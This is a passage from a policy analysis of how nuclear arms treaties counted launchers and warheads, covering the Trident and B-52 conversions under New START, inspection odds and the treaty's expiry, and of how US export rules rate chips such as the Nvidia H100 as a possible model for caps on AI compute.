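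START II, by contrast, let each side move up to 100 bombers to conventional work without converting them, provided they had never counted as cruise-missile carriers. The owner had to base them apart from nuclear bombers and at least 100 km from nuclear storage, stop training their crews for nuclear missions, and give them a difference visible to satellites. It could return a bomber to nuclear work after 90 days' notice, but that aircraft then needed another visible difference and could never go back to conventional work. Returning a bomber would have required almost no materials, so the negotiators relied on delay, distance and the limit of one return per bomber.

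### Launchers that counted after their weapons had gone

Ukraine is the clearest case. According to the Arms Control Association, START I still attributed 1,226 warheads to Ukraine in January 1997, after the real ones had gone to Russia, and 526 three years later. Of those 526, 270 belonged to SS-24 missiles, which counted as ten warheads each, and 256 to bombers, which counted as eight each. That works out to 27 missiles and 32 bombers.

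Ukraine was counted as having 526 warheads but could fire none, because its missiles had no warheads and only Russia could have supplied them. The other parties could still use the count to measure how much dismantling remained, since it could fall only as Ukraine cut up missiles and aircraft. START I assumed that launchers were hard to replace and that their owner could always find warheads. This was true of the United States and Russia, which had thousands of warheads in storage, but not of Ukraine, which had given all of its warheads away.

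Some American launchers and bombers also still counted under START I after they stopped carrying nuclear weapons. The January 2000 total for the Minuteman III was 1,908 warheads, or 636 launchers at three each, but Air & Space Forces Magazine put the force at 500 missiles that October. The other 136 launchers were probably silos that the Air Force had emptied but not yet destroyed. In 2009, 100 empty silos still counted, of which 50 had held Peacekeepers until 2005 and 50 had held Minuteman IIIs until 2008. The Navy also rebuilt four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles but left their missile sections in place. According to the Congressional Research Service, each boat therefore still counted as 24 missiles with eight warheads each, or 768 warheads for the four. The B-1 bombers no longer carried nuclear weapons but still counted as one warhead each because the United States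 had not formally converted them.

The Air Force and Navy disliked paying to destroy equipment just to correct a number everyone knew was too high. Russia also complained about the cost of elimination. Both governments therefore entered the New START talks wanting cheaper rules.

### Four tubes on every Trident submarine

New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to a total of 800 launchers and bombers that included empty launchers and bombers under repair. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the higher limit was meant to prevent breakout by keeping either side from holding large numbers of empty launchers in reserve. Either side could remove a launcher from both totals by making it "incapable" of using missiles, or a bomber by making it "incapable" of using nuclear weapons.

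The treaty's protocol gave the owner several ways to take a launcher out of the count. It could still dig up a silo or blast it, but it could also fill the hole with earth or gravel. It could shrink a submarine tube until the smallest missile no longer fitted, or remove parts that a launch required. For either type of launcher, it could also devise its own method. It might have to show the other side how a new method worked, but the Congressional Research Service reads the treaty as giving the other side no right to reject it. The owner also had to exhibit the first converted item of each type and keep each converted submarine at a base, open to inspection, for 30 days.

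The United States had fourteen submarines with 24 Trident tubes each, 336 in all. It disabled four tubes on every boat, which took 56 out of the count and left 280. Scrapping two submarines would have removed only 48. Crews took out the gas generators, which push the missile out of its tube, and bolted the covers shut, according to *New START controversies* (2018) by Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists estimated from State Department data that nine boats were finished by March 2017, with twenty tubes still to be disabled on the other five.

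The Air Force converted 41 B-52Hs to carry only conventional weapons. Pentagon officials had foreseen in 2000 that it would be hard to prove such a conversion to Moscow. The conventional version of the air-launched cruise missile looks the same as the nuclear one from outside. An official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that proving a B-52 could not carry the nuclear missile would mean removing the mountings, which would also stop it carrying the conventional one. No other American aircraft could fire the conventional version. Under New START the Air Force instead removed the equipment that connects a nuclear weapon to the aircraft. Podvig understands that this mainly involved a socket, and observes that the absence of the equipment behind the socket is hard to verify.

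### What it means to confirm a conversion

Russia objected when both sides reached the treaty's limits in February 2018. Its Foreign Ministry, as TASS reported on 27 February, said the United States had met them partly by unilaterally excluding 56 Trident launchers and 41 B-52H bombers, after converting them in a way Russia could not confirm. In U.S. government data for March 2019, the American total of launchers and bombers was exactly 800, the treaty's ceiling. Including the disputed 97 would have raised it to 897.

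Russia also complained about four training silos at American missile bases. START I had counted them as "silo training launchers". New START's definition covered only "full-scale" training launchers, and the United States stopped reporting the four because they cannot fire a missile. Podvig largely sides with the United States and suggests that it could settle the matter by showing the Russians a silo, since one of the bases once offered public tours of its silo.

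New START required each side to convert systems in a way that let the other confirm the results, and the argument over the tubes was about what "confirm" meant. The United States took the result to be a tube that could not launch a missile, which Russian inspectors could check for as long as the treaty lasted. The text did not require the change to be permanent. Russia held that a tube was still a launcher if it could take a missile again after some work in a dockyard.

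Podvig at first thought Russia was probably right. As he understood it, the United States did not dispute that the change was reversible. He wrote that the 56 tubes looked more like empty launchers, which would still count toward the ceiling of 800, and that the United States should pour concrete into them. He softened this view after a reader pointed out that the protocol let the owner use any one of the listed procedures, including removing parts. Another reader objected that concrete would upset a submarine's buoyancy. This reader also noted that Russian SS-N-23 tubes have no gas generators, so it was unclear what Russia would have had to remove from its own submarines. Podvig replied that negotiators had left the procedures vague partly because Russia had complained about the cost of those in START I.

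The treaty's text favours the American position, but the 800 ceiling is meant to restrict holding empty launchers in reserve, which supports the Russian one. The ceiling does little if an owner can remove launchers from the count by unbolting a part and keeping it in a warehouse.

In 2017 the two governments considered issuing a joint statement that they agreed to disagree, but they did not issue it. By 2018 a Russian official was saying that Moscow would discuss extending the treaty only after the United States returned to full compliance, and the Russian ambassador said something similar in 2019. Russia nevertheless agreed to the extension in February 2021. Three months later, according to The New Daily (2021), its Foreign Ministry repeated the complaint with the same figures of 56 launchers, 41 bombers and four silos. The United States replied that it was in full compliance and stood by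 its procedures, according to Worthy News' *Russia Raises Concerns Over U.S. Implementation of Arms Control Treaty*. When the treaty expired, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) cited an "unsatisfactory state of affairs" in carrying out parts of it as background to Russia's 2023 suspension of the treaty. That phrase very likely covers the conversions.

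Russia's 2018 and 2021 statements did not list the four cruise-missile submarines, although their tubes are the same size as those on the other Trident boats and the Navy had left them in place. New START had a separate agreement for these four. The United States had to exhibit each one, and Russia could re-inspect them six times over the life of the treaty to check that nobody had changed the tubes back. The submarines may have caused less trouble because both sides had signed this specific agreement in advance.

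### When a count may fall

The cases suggest that a count should fall only after a change that the other side can see, that is costly for the owner to reverse, and that inspectors have had a chance to check. None of the treaties states the principle in these terms. The SS-18 silos would have met all three conditions. The converted Trident tubes met the inspection condition, and the B-52Hs also had visible differences, but neither conversion was costly to reverse. Defense News' *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (2024) gives that price for about 30 aircraft, or about $150,000 each. In 1982 the Air Force was willing to pay more than twice that per aircraft just to add strakelets, the marks on the wing that identified cruise-missile carriers.

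A treaty can make a conversion harder to reverse without requiring physical changes such as pouring concrete. START II's bombers would have been easy to switch back, so the treaty required 90 days' notice and allowed each aircraft to switch only once. These rules work only while the owner obeys the treaty, so they protect against quiet cheating but not after a withdrawal.

No published proposal applies these rules to computing power, but they would transfer fairly easily. Under a cap that counted each AI chip at an agreed value, an operator might ask for a lower value because it had disconnected the fast links that large training runs need. If a technician could reconnect the cables over a weekend, this would be the same credit the United States got for the Trident tubes. START I's timing for bombers would suit chips well: new chips would count on the day they arrived, and a reduction would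 take effect only after inspectors had visited or the time for a visit had passed. Where a change is unavoidably easy to undo, a ceiling like the 1,250 would help. If a country had a million chips and counted the maximum of 200,000 at half value, its total would be 900,000. Reconverting them all would add 100,000, or 11%, and the regulator could calculate that limit in advance without any inspections.

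### How many warheads could have gone back

The public American figures for March 2019 allow a fairly direct test of how much the reversible conversions under New START mattered. The 398 deployed Minuteman IIIs carried one warhead each. Since the missiles carried a total of 1,316 warheads, the 209 deployed Tridents must have carried 918, or 4.4 each. The Federation of American Scientists had arrived at the same average for a single submarine in 2017, with 88 warheads on 20 missiles.

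| American reserve in March 2019 | Load assumed after reloading | Warheads added |
|---|---|---|
| 398 deployed Minuteman IIIs | 3 each | 796 |
| 209 deployed Trident IIs | 8 each | 754 |
| 56 converted Trident tubes | 8 each | 448 |
| 41 converted B-52Hs | 20 each | 820 |

The figures are upper estimates because they use START I's numbers for missiles and a full set of cruise missiles for each B-52H. Some Minuteman IIIs may have mounts that take only one warhead, and the United States would need enough spare warheads for all these loads. It did have the missiles, since the data list 239 Tridents outside launch tubes. About 30 of the 41 bombers were in the active fleet, and the other 11 were probably in storage. Leaving those out would reduce the last line to 600.

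The conversions that Russia disputed could have added as many as 1,268 warheads. The missiles outside that dispute could have added 1,550, which happens to equal New START's limit on warheads. New START counted the warheads each missile carried, so removing some lowered the count without any change to the hardware. Podvig likewise wrote that the United States had a sizable capacity to add warheads with or without the converted tubes. It could have permanently disabled all 56 tubes and still kept most of that capacity.

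Russia's estimate was higher. Interfax quoted Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov as saying that the United States could put up to 2,000 warheads on its converted bombers and submarine launchers. The 56 tubes and 41 bombers could not carry that many at the loads in the table. If Ryabkov was also counting the cruise-missile submarines, their 96 tubes at eight warheads each would add 768 and bring the total to 2,036, close to his figure. The Interfax report does not break the figure down.

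No comparable public breakdown exists for Russia. In 2009, START I's count exceeded the number of warheads loaded and ready by 1,393 for Russia and 3,714 for the United States. Both figures overstate the reserve because they include items that could not quickly return to use, but the difference between them explains why Russia cared more about how an item left the count.

American officials began planning to use the reserve before the treaty ended. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* reports that a congressional commission called in 2023 for plans to add warheads to ICBMs, return some B-52Hs to nuclear work and reopen the Trident tubes. Congress has since demanded annual briefings on how the government is carrying out the recommendations. After New START expired, Gebara (2026) told a House subcommittee in written testimony that no formal agreement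 constrains the relationship with Russia. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that Air Force Global Strike Command has said it is ready, if ordered, to restore nuclear weapons to the entire B-52 fleet and load more warheads on the Minuteman III. Russian inspectors could have checked the converted bombers only while the treaty was in force, and the Air Force kept the ability to convert them back.

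## New START: counting the warheads actually on each missile

New START counted the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile toward a limit of 1,550 warheads, instead of assigning each missile an agreed number. A country that removed one warhead from a missile therefore lowered its total by one. To check the count, inspectors had to learn more about the other side's missiles than START I had allowed. The two governments agreed to this after almost seven years under SORT, which limited warheads but set no common way of counting them.

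### SORT: a limit without a rule

SORT's first article, printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, limits strategic warheads "as stated by" the US and Russian presidents in November and December 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2011), George W. Bush promised to cut to between 1,700 and 2,200 "operationally deployed" warheads. The same day, Vladimir Putin promised to try to respond in kind but gave no figure. The limit applied from 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire.

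Russia had asked for counting rules like START I's. By some reports it wanted stricter ones, which would have counted each missile at the most warheads it could carry, even after some had been removed. The United States refused because its planned force would then have counted as nearly 4,000 warheads, including those assigned to converted submarines, boats in overhaul and bombers on conventional duty. It also wanted to be free to put removed warheads back on its missiles. Russia gave way in early May 2002, a few weeks before the signing.

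American negotiators suggested that each side declare the warhead load of each type of missile and that inspectors confirm no missile carried more, but the treaty left this check out. START I inspections continued until December 2009, only to confirm that no missile exceeded its attributed number of warheads.

### One force, three totals

The American force of early 2009 had three sizes, depending on the counting rule. The START I column below comes from the U.S. State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The other two columns are reconstructed from totals and descriptions published by the Union of Concerned Scientists.

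| Part of the force | START I | American count under SORT | New START's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III missiles | 1,250 | 550 | 550 |
| Trident missiles | 3,264 | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| Bombers | 1,062 | 500 | 60 |
| Total | 5,576 | 2,202 | 1,762 |

The START I total is more than three times the New START total. Most of the difference comes from submarines, where START I counted 2,112 more warheads than SORT or New START did. Of these, 1,152 came from missiles that START I counted as carrying eight warheads each, when they carried four on average. Another 384 belonged to two boats in overhaul. The remaining 576 almost certainly belonged to the four boats that the Navy had rebuilt for cruise missiles, whose 96 tubes by then counted as six warheads each instead of eight. For bombers, the gap between SORT and New START comes from New START's rule of counting one warhead per aircraft.

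Attributed totals can also change when the force barely changes. The US total under START I had risen to 5,916 by July 2009, although the country had ten fewer missiles and bombers than in January.

The first official New START count, for 5 February 2011, gave the United States 1,800 warheads and Russia 1,537 (*Nuclear Arsenal Cut Lower Than New START Requires*, The Moscow Times, 2011). Russia was therefore under the limit of 1,550 on the day the treaty took effect. The American figure was higher than the 1,762 estimated for 2009, even though the United States had removed warheads since then. This was probably because the treaty counted bombers by their equipment, while the estimate included only the 60 bombers assigned to nuclear missions.

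### From the database to the silo

New START, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* of April 2010, counts each reentry vehicle on a deployed missile as one warhead. Even this simple rule needed some conventions. A reentry vehicle with a conventional explosive counted as a warhead, but decoys, ballast and other non-nuclear objects did not count if the missile carried at least one nuclear warhead.

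The two governments kept a shared database of launchers, missiles and bombers. They updated it every six months and notified each other of changes in between. If a crew lifted a missile out of its silo for maintenance, both the missile and the silo became "non-deployed", and the owner had to report the change within five days. Under START I, American monitors had watched the Russian missile plant at Votkinsk continuously. New START instead required 48 hours' notice before any solid-fuel missile left a factory, so that satellites could look for it.

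Every missile and bomber also had a permanent identifier. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the owner used its own technology to mark the identifier on the missile's first stage and repeated it on or near the launcher. Inspectors could read it on the missile they chose and on every spare missile at the site. A missile whose identifier was missing from the database would have been evidence of a hidden stock.

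Each side could make eighteen short-notice inspections a year. Eight went to storage sites, repair plants and similar places. The other ten went to operating bases, and only these included a count of warheads. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a visit to a base with missile silos went like this:

1. At least 32 hours before landing, the inspecting side announced that a team was coming, without naming the base.
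2. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base in writing.
3. Within another hour, the host had to keep the silo doors there closed, stop any work on reentry vehicles and let no missile leave.
4. The host had 24 hours to bring the team to the base. There an escort handed over a written list with the number of warheads on each missile.
5. Only then did the team leader choose one missile. At the silo, the inspectors used a satellite receiver to confirm that they were at the right one.
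6. The host prepared the front of the missile, out of sight if it wished, and put covers over the reentry vehicles to hide their design. As under START I, each inspector could look for up to 15 minutes from no more than five metres away.
7. The inspectors then checked the vehicles and the space under the missile's shroud for any reentry vehicle that the crew might have removed.

The covers could not be so large or shapeless that they hid how many objects were underneath. The host could declare that an object was not nuclear and prove it with a neutron counter. The inspectors chose a spot on the object and took two readings, and the object passed if the average was no higher than a limit calculated from the background radiation.

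The host had to list a warhead count for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would choose. If a missile carried more warheads than listed, the crew could correct this only by opening the silo during the freeze, when satellites might be watching. A missile listed with six warheads had to carry exactly six, whereas START I set only a maximum.

The rule also made some older checks unnecessary. Flight-test data mattered under START I because tests determined the number of warheads attributed to each missile type, but the data are little help in determining what a particular missile carries today. The Union of Concerned Scientists calculates that one New START base visit accomplished as much as two START I inspections, and that inspectors had 35 Russian sites to cover instead of about 70.

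Submarines and mobile missiles are often away from their bases, which could have left inspectors with few missiles to choose from. If fewer than half of the land-based missiles assigned to a base were present, or fewer than 30% of the submarine missiles, the team could go to another base or fly home without using one of its ten visits.

### What ten missiles can show

Suppose a country declares 1,500 warheads on 400 missiles and secretly adds 300. If it puts one extra warhead on each of 300 missiles, three out of four random picks will expose it, and the chance that ten picks all miss is about one in a million. A more careful cheat would put five extra warheads on each of 60 missiles. Each pick then has a 15% chance of finding an overloaded missile, and the chance of finding at least one in a year is

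1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 80%.

After two years it is about 96%.

Ten inspections in a year could find no discrepancy even if many missiles were overloaded. If 104 of the 400 missiles (26%) were overloaded, ten random picks would miss them all about one time in twenty. A year without a discrepancy therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, more than about 104 overloaded missiles, and five such years rule out more than about 23. These figures assume that all ten inspections each year take place at missile bases and that the number of overloaded missiles stays the same.

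Inspectors could pick a silo where a satellite had photographed odd activity instead of choosing at random, so the real odds of detection were better than the calculated odds. Hiding all the overloaded missiles at one base would not have helped much. A side could visit at most two facilities twice in a year, so ten visits reached at least eight facilities.

Baker found no known major failure in the monitoring systems of START I, New START and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. These systems detected the few known serious violations. Undetected violations would not appear in this record, so the finding is reassuring but not conclusive.

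Inspections under a compute cap could follow the same order as New START inspections. A data centre's operator would first file a log of every job, and the inspector would then choose a few jobs to check in full. But the inspector would be checking records of finished work, whereas a missile inspector could look at the warheads themselves.

### The end of access

In March 2020 the two governments paused inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic but kept exchanging data and notifications. In August 2022, when the United States wanted to resume them, Russia withdrew all its sites from inspection, arguing that Western sanctions on flights and visas kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. Russia relied on a clause that allowed temporary exemptions in exceptional circumstances. The American analysis of the treaty had described these exemptions as infrequent and gave a natural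 disaster and an air base busy with a military operation as examples.

Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty, and linked the decision to Western support for Ukraine. Russia said it would stay within the treaty's limits, but it stopped sending data. The United States withheld its own data in response and stopped most notifications that June. From then on, neither side had a current declaration from the other to compare with its satellite observations.

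The treaty allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two sides used in 2021. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the main limits for another year. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Donald Trump turned the offer down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. New START expired on 5 February 2026.

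Two days later Lewis and Stein (2026), in the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026), quoted a source who said there was no dialogue and Russia saw no point in further proposals. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, had already blamed Washington in Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), saying the United States was ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", presumably the stored warheads it could put back on its missiles.

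Official statements in the autumn were a little warmer. On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, said that a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible (RIA Novosti, a Russian state agency, 2026, *US Allows for a New Arms Limitation Treaty*). Three days later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. No negotiations had begun by the start of December.

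### What satellites can still count

The Arms Control Association proposes that the nuclear powers freeze their numbers of long-range missiles and bombers and pledge not to add warheads to the ones they have. Satellites could check most of the freeze, because silos, submarine tubes and bombers are visible. Mobile launchers would be harder to check without factory notices and identifiers. Satellites cannot replace the New START inspectors who used to check promises like the warhead pledge. New START also banned each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding weapons in ways that impeded verification, but that ban lapsed with the treaty.

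Earlier estimates show roughly how accurately outsiders can count warheads without access. In early 2009 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *US nuclear forces 2009* (2009) put the American count under SORT at 2,200, and the official figure for 5 February was 2,203, as Kristensen (2009) noted in *State Department Confirms FAS Warhead Estimate*. It helps that American officials publish a good deal about their forces. For Russia, both Kristensen and the Union of Concerned Scientists estimated in spring 2010 that New START's rule would give about 1,740 warheads. Ten months later Russia declared 1,537. Russia may have retired some missiles in the meantime, and others probably carried fewer warheads than outsiders assumed. The gap of about 200 warheads is roughly 13% of the treaty's limit, and it arose soon after START I's inspections had ended. By December 2026 nobody had inspected a missile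 for more than six years.

START I's attributed numbers would have been a more durable measurement. Under them, the American force of March 2019 would have counted as 3,248 warheads: 1,194 on Minuteman IIIs, 1,672 on Tridents and 382 for bombers. Anyone with satellite photographs and a list of missile types could have worked out nearly the same total after the inspectors left, and could still do so now.

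Without inspections, the attributed numbers would have been more reliable for some missiles than for others. The SS-18 counted as ten warheads, which was its tested maximum, but the Minuteman III counted as three and had flown with seven, so its number depended on inspectors. An attributed number stays reliable after inspectors lose access if it is close to the most that the missile can carry.

That is also why the United States would probably have refused it. A limit of 1,550, counted with START I's numbers, would have forced it to scrap about half of its deployed missiles and bombers, while a limit of 3,300 would have let it more than double the warheads they carried. It had turned down the same bargain in 2002. A different counting rule would not have kept the treaty in force either, since Russia's stated reasons for suspending it were unrelated to counting.

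Designers of a cap on computing power face the same choice between a total that auditors must keep confirming and one that outsiders can estimate from the hardware. If auditors lost access to a data centre, outsiders would not know how much computing it had done, but an estimate based on its number of chips would still be roughly right for a while. That estimate would go out of date much faster than a count of missiles in fixed silos, because companies keep buying chips and can move them to other buildings.

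## Export controls: a fixed performance rating for each type of chip

An export official deciding whether a company may ship a computer abroad cannot know what the buyer will run on it. Since 1991, the United States has therefore rated computers by what their design could do at full speed. This rating is an attributed number, as in START I. Two identical chips have the same rating even if one runs constantly and the other is never used.

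The number that arms treaties assigned to a missile was added to a national total, whereas a chip's rating has usually decided only whether the exporter needs a licence. This difference matters for understanding what chip makers did after 2022.

### Composite Theoretical Performance

From August 1991 to April 2006 the rating was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops. The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) sets out the calculation for a machine's "computing elements", which are roughly its arithmetic units:

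1. Find each element's rate, R. For numbers with fractions, this is one divided by the time of an addition or a multiplication in microseconds, whichever gives the higher rate. An element that only adds whole numbers gets a third of its rate.
2. Adjust R for the length of the numbers. The theoretical performance is TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96), where WL is the length in bits. A 64-bit element keeps its full rate and a 32-bit element keeps two thirds.
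3. Add the elements up, fastest first: CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ.

The coefficients C allowed for the time processors lose when they work together, so nobody had to measure the actual loss on each machine. For elements that shared a memory, C was 0.75. For elements with separate memories and fast links between them, C was 0.75 up to the 32nd element, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. Slow links lowered it further. A machine with 300 elements of 1,000 Mtops each, with separate memories and fast links, would have rated about 143,000 Mtops instead of 300,000.

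The formula did not add together the performance of computers joined by an ordinary office network. According to GAO's *Export Controls*, exporters needed a licence to ship a machine above 28,000 Mtops to countries of concern, but people had clustered smaller, uncontrolled machines to reach 70,000 Mtops. GAO called the control on individual machines ineffective.

Regulators also had to raise the thresholds as faster machines came on the market. In 1994 the Bureau of Export Administration (1994), the Commerce Department agency that ran the controls, raised the rating that defined a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 Mtops. The limit for exports to countries of concern later rose from 12,500 to 28,000 Mtops because, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), machines up to that level were so widely available that no lower limit was enforceable. By 2002 that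 limit was 190,000, according to GAO. An export threshold can rise with the market because its purpose is to keep buyers some distance behind, but a cap on computing power would not limit it if the cap rose whenever chips improved.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

By 2004 American officials had concluded that CTP ranked computers badly. Cheap processors had acquired instructions for sound and video that handled many short numbers at once. CTP counted these operations and could overstate a machine's value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains, CTP treated clusters of cheap processors as equal to the specialised machines that mattered most for national security. (The bureau is the Bureau of Export Administration under a newer name.)

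Its replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, which is its clock speed multiplied by the number of results it produces per cycle. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The rating is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), and export controls applied to computers rated above 0.75 WT.

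The APP weights resemble START I's bomber discounts, but officials based the weights on an estimate. They compared the share of peak speed that the two kinds of machine reached on real applications and standard tests, and chose 0.3 as a rough approximation of the difference. The weights are therefore a precedent for a discount based on typical utilization, which an agency can estimate once for a whole class without metering individual machines.

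The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) works through several examples, and two of them use processors with the same rate:

| System | Processors | APP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers on an office network, four processors each | 4,096 | 0.00624 WT |
| Cray XT3 supercomputer | 4,096 | 6.39 WT |

The Cray was rated more than a thousand times higher because it had a specially designed network. APP kept the old exclusion for ordinary networks, so the server cluster was rated as a single server, whether it had ten servers or ten thousand. This avoided controls on goods that anyone could buy, but the same rule would make a cap ineffective, since an owner could add servers indefinitely without raising the count.

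APP is still in use, and in 2023 its main threshold was 70 WT, about 93 times the original level. But any processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic gets a rating of zero. Officials removed shorter operations from the calculation in 2006 because they inflated the ratings, and AI developers mostly train models with these operations, using 16-bit and 8-bit numbers.

### The present rating of an Nvidia H100

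The United States began to control AI chips in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines the present measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these multiplies two numbers and adds a third, so the formula counts it as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. The calculation covers every processing unit on the chip, and if number formats give different results, the highest result counts.

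Nvidia advertises the H100, the best-known AI chip, at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. The rule disregards this shortcut, which halves the speed to 989.5 trillion. The advertised figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the rating is

989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

The H100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same result.

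Every H100 has the same rating, however it is used. The 2006 guide says that a rating for export control must be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and reducible to one number. It describes the result as a "not to exceed" value. An H100 that trains a model at 40% utilization does about 400 trillion operations per second but still counts as 989.5 trillion, about two and a half times its actual rate.

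An auditor needs only the chip's design and the number of chips to calculate that upper bound. Measuring the work itself would require trustworthy meters, which do not yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers built them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's control software. Tamper-resistant meters might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

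The count of chips can still be wrong. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men sent servers to China illegally and set out non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial numbers, for inspectors to find. The paper recommends that inspectors check serial numbers on a random sample of chips and also test that the equipment runs. It adds that American export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many are on the site now.

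### Chips built to fit under the rule

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip came under the strict controls only if it had a rating of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed and slower links, and then did the same with the H100 to make the H800. Both chips were legal to sell. The table applies the rules to Nvidia's specifications:

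| Chip | TPP | TPP per mm² | Link speed, GB/s | Caught in 2022 | Caught in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

A year later the bureau acknowledged that chips below its thresholds could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it had banned. According to the National Law Review, the revised rule replaced the test of link speed with one of performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors. From November 2023 the strictest controls applied to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Sellers could ship some weaker chips to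 China if they notified the bureau and it raised no objection within 25 days.

The density test was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. If Nvidia had cut an H100 into four, each piece would have had a performance rating of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density of 19.4 would still have been well above the density limit.

Nvidia also designed a chip, the H20, to fit the new rule. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 escaped both bands if its density was below 3.2, which required at least 750 mm² of silicon. The H20 had about 814 mm², the same as the H100, and 15% of the H100's rating. However, it could read its memory faster than the H100. The rating did not cover memory, although memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can answer users' questions. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China,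 but the government began to allow sales again a few months later.

The A800 and H800 got round a threshold, but a cap on the sum of chips' ratings would have no per-chip threshold to get round. An H800 would have added 15,832 to its owner's total, the same as an H100, and four quarter-size chips would have added as much as one full-size chip. The H20's approach would still work, though. If TPP were capped, designers would improve whatever it leaves out, such as memory and links between chips, so that each rated unit did more useful work, much as the Soviet Union got more out of each silo with the SS-19.

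The 2023 rule also exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their maker neither designs nor markets them for data centres. A cap could not copy this exemption, because a buyer could still fill a data centre with these chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 15 January 2025 the Federal Register (2025) published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It came closer than any other regulation to a national ceiling on computing power measured in attributed units. Eighteen close partners of the United States could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. The rule allocated most other countries 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027.

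At 15,832 per chip, that is about 50,000 H100s, or about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200, which rates about 36,000. Because the limit was set in rated performance, it did not loosen with each new generation of chips, as a limit on the number of chips would have.

The allocation had large exceptions, all in the same unit:

- A country that signed an agreement with Washington could double its allocation.
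- A company that met security requirements could apply for an allocation of its own, outside the national one, which rose to 5,064 million TPP by the end of 2027. That is about 320,000 H100s, more than six times the basic allocation of the country where the company built its data centre.
- Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, a single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using up the national allocation.

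The allocation therefore did not limit a country's total computing power. It also covered shipments rather than the stock of chips, so it did not count chips a country already had and gave no credit for chips that wore out. The United States set it alone, and unlike the parties to START I, the countries concerned had not agreed to it and had no duty to declare anything.

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. As a result, no government has tried to keep a running total of the rated performance of a country's chips and defend that total against a buyer who disputed it.

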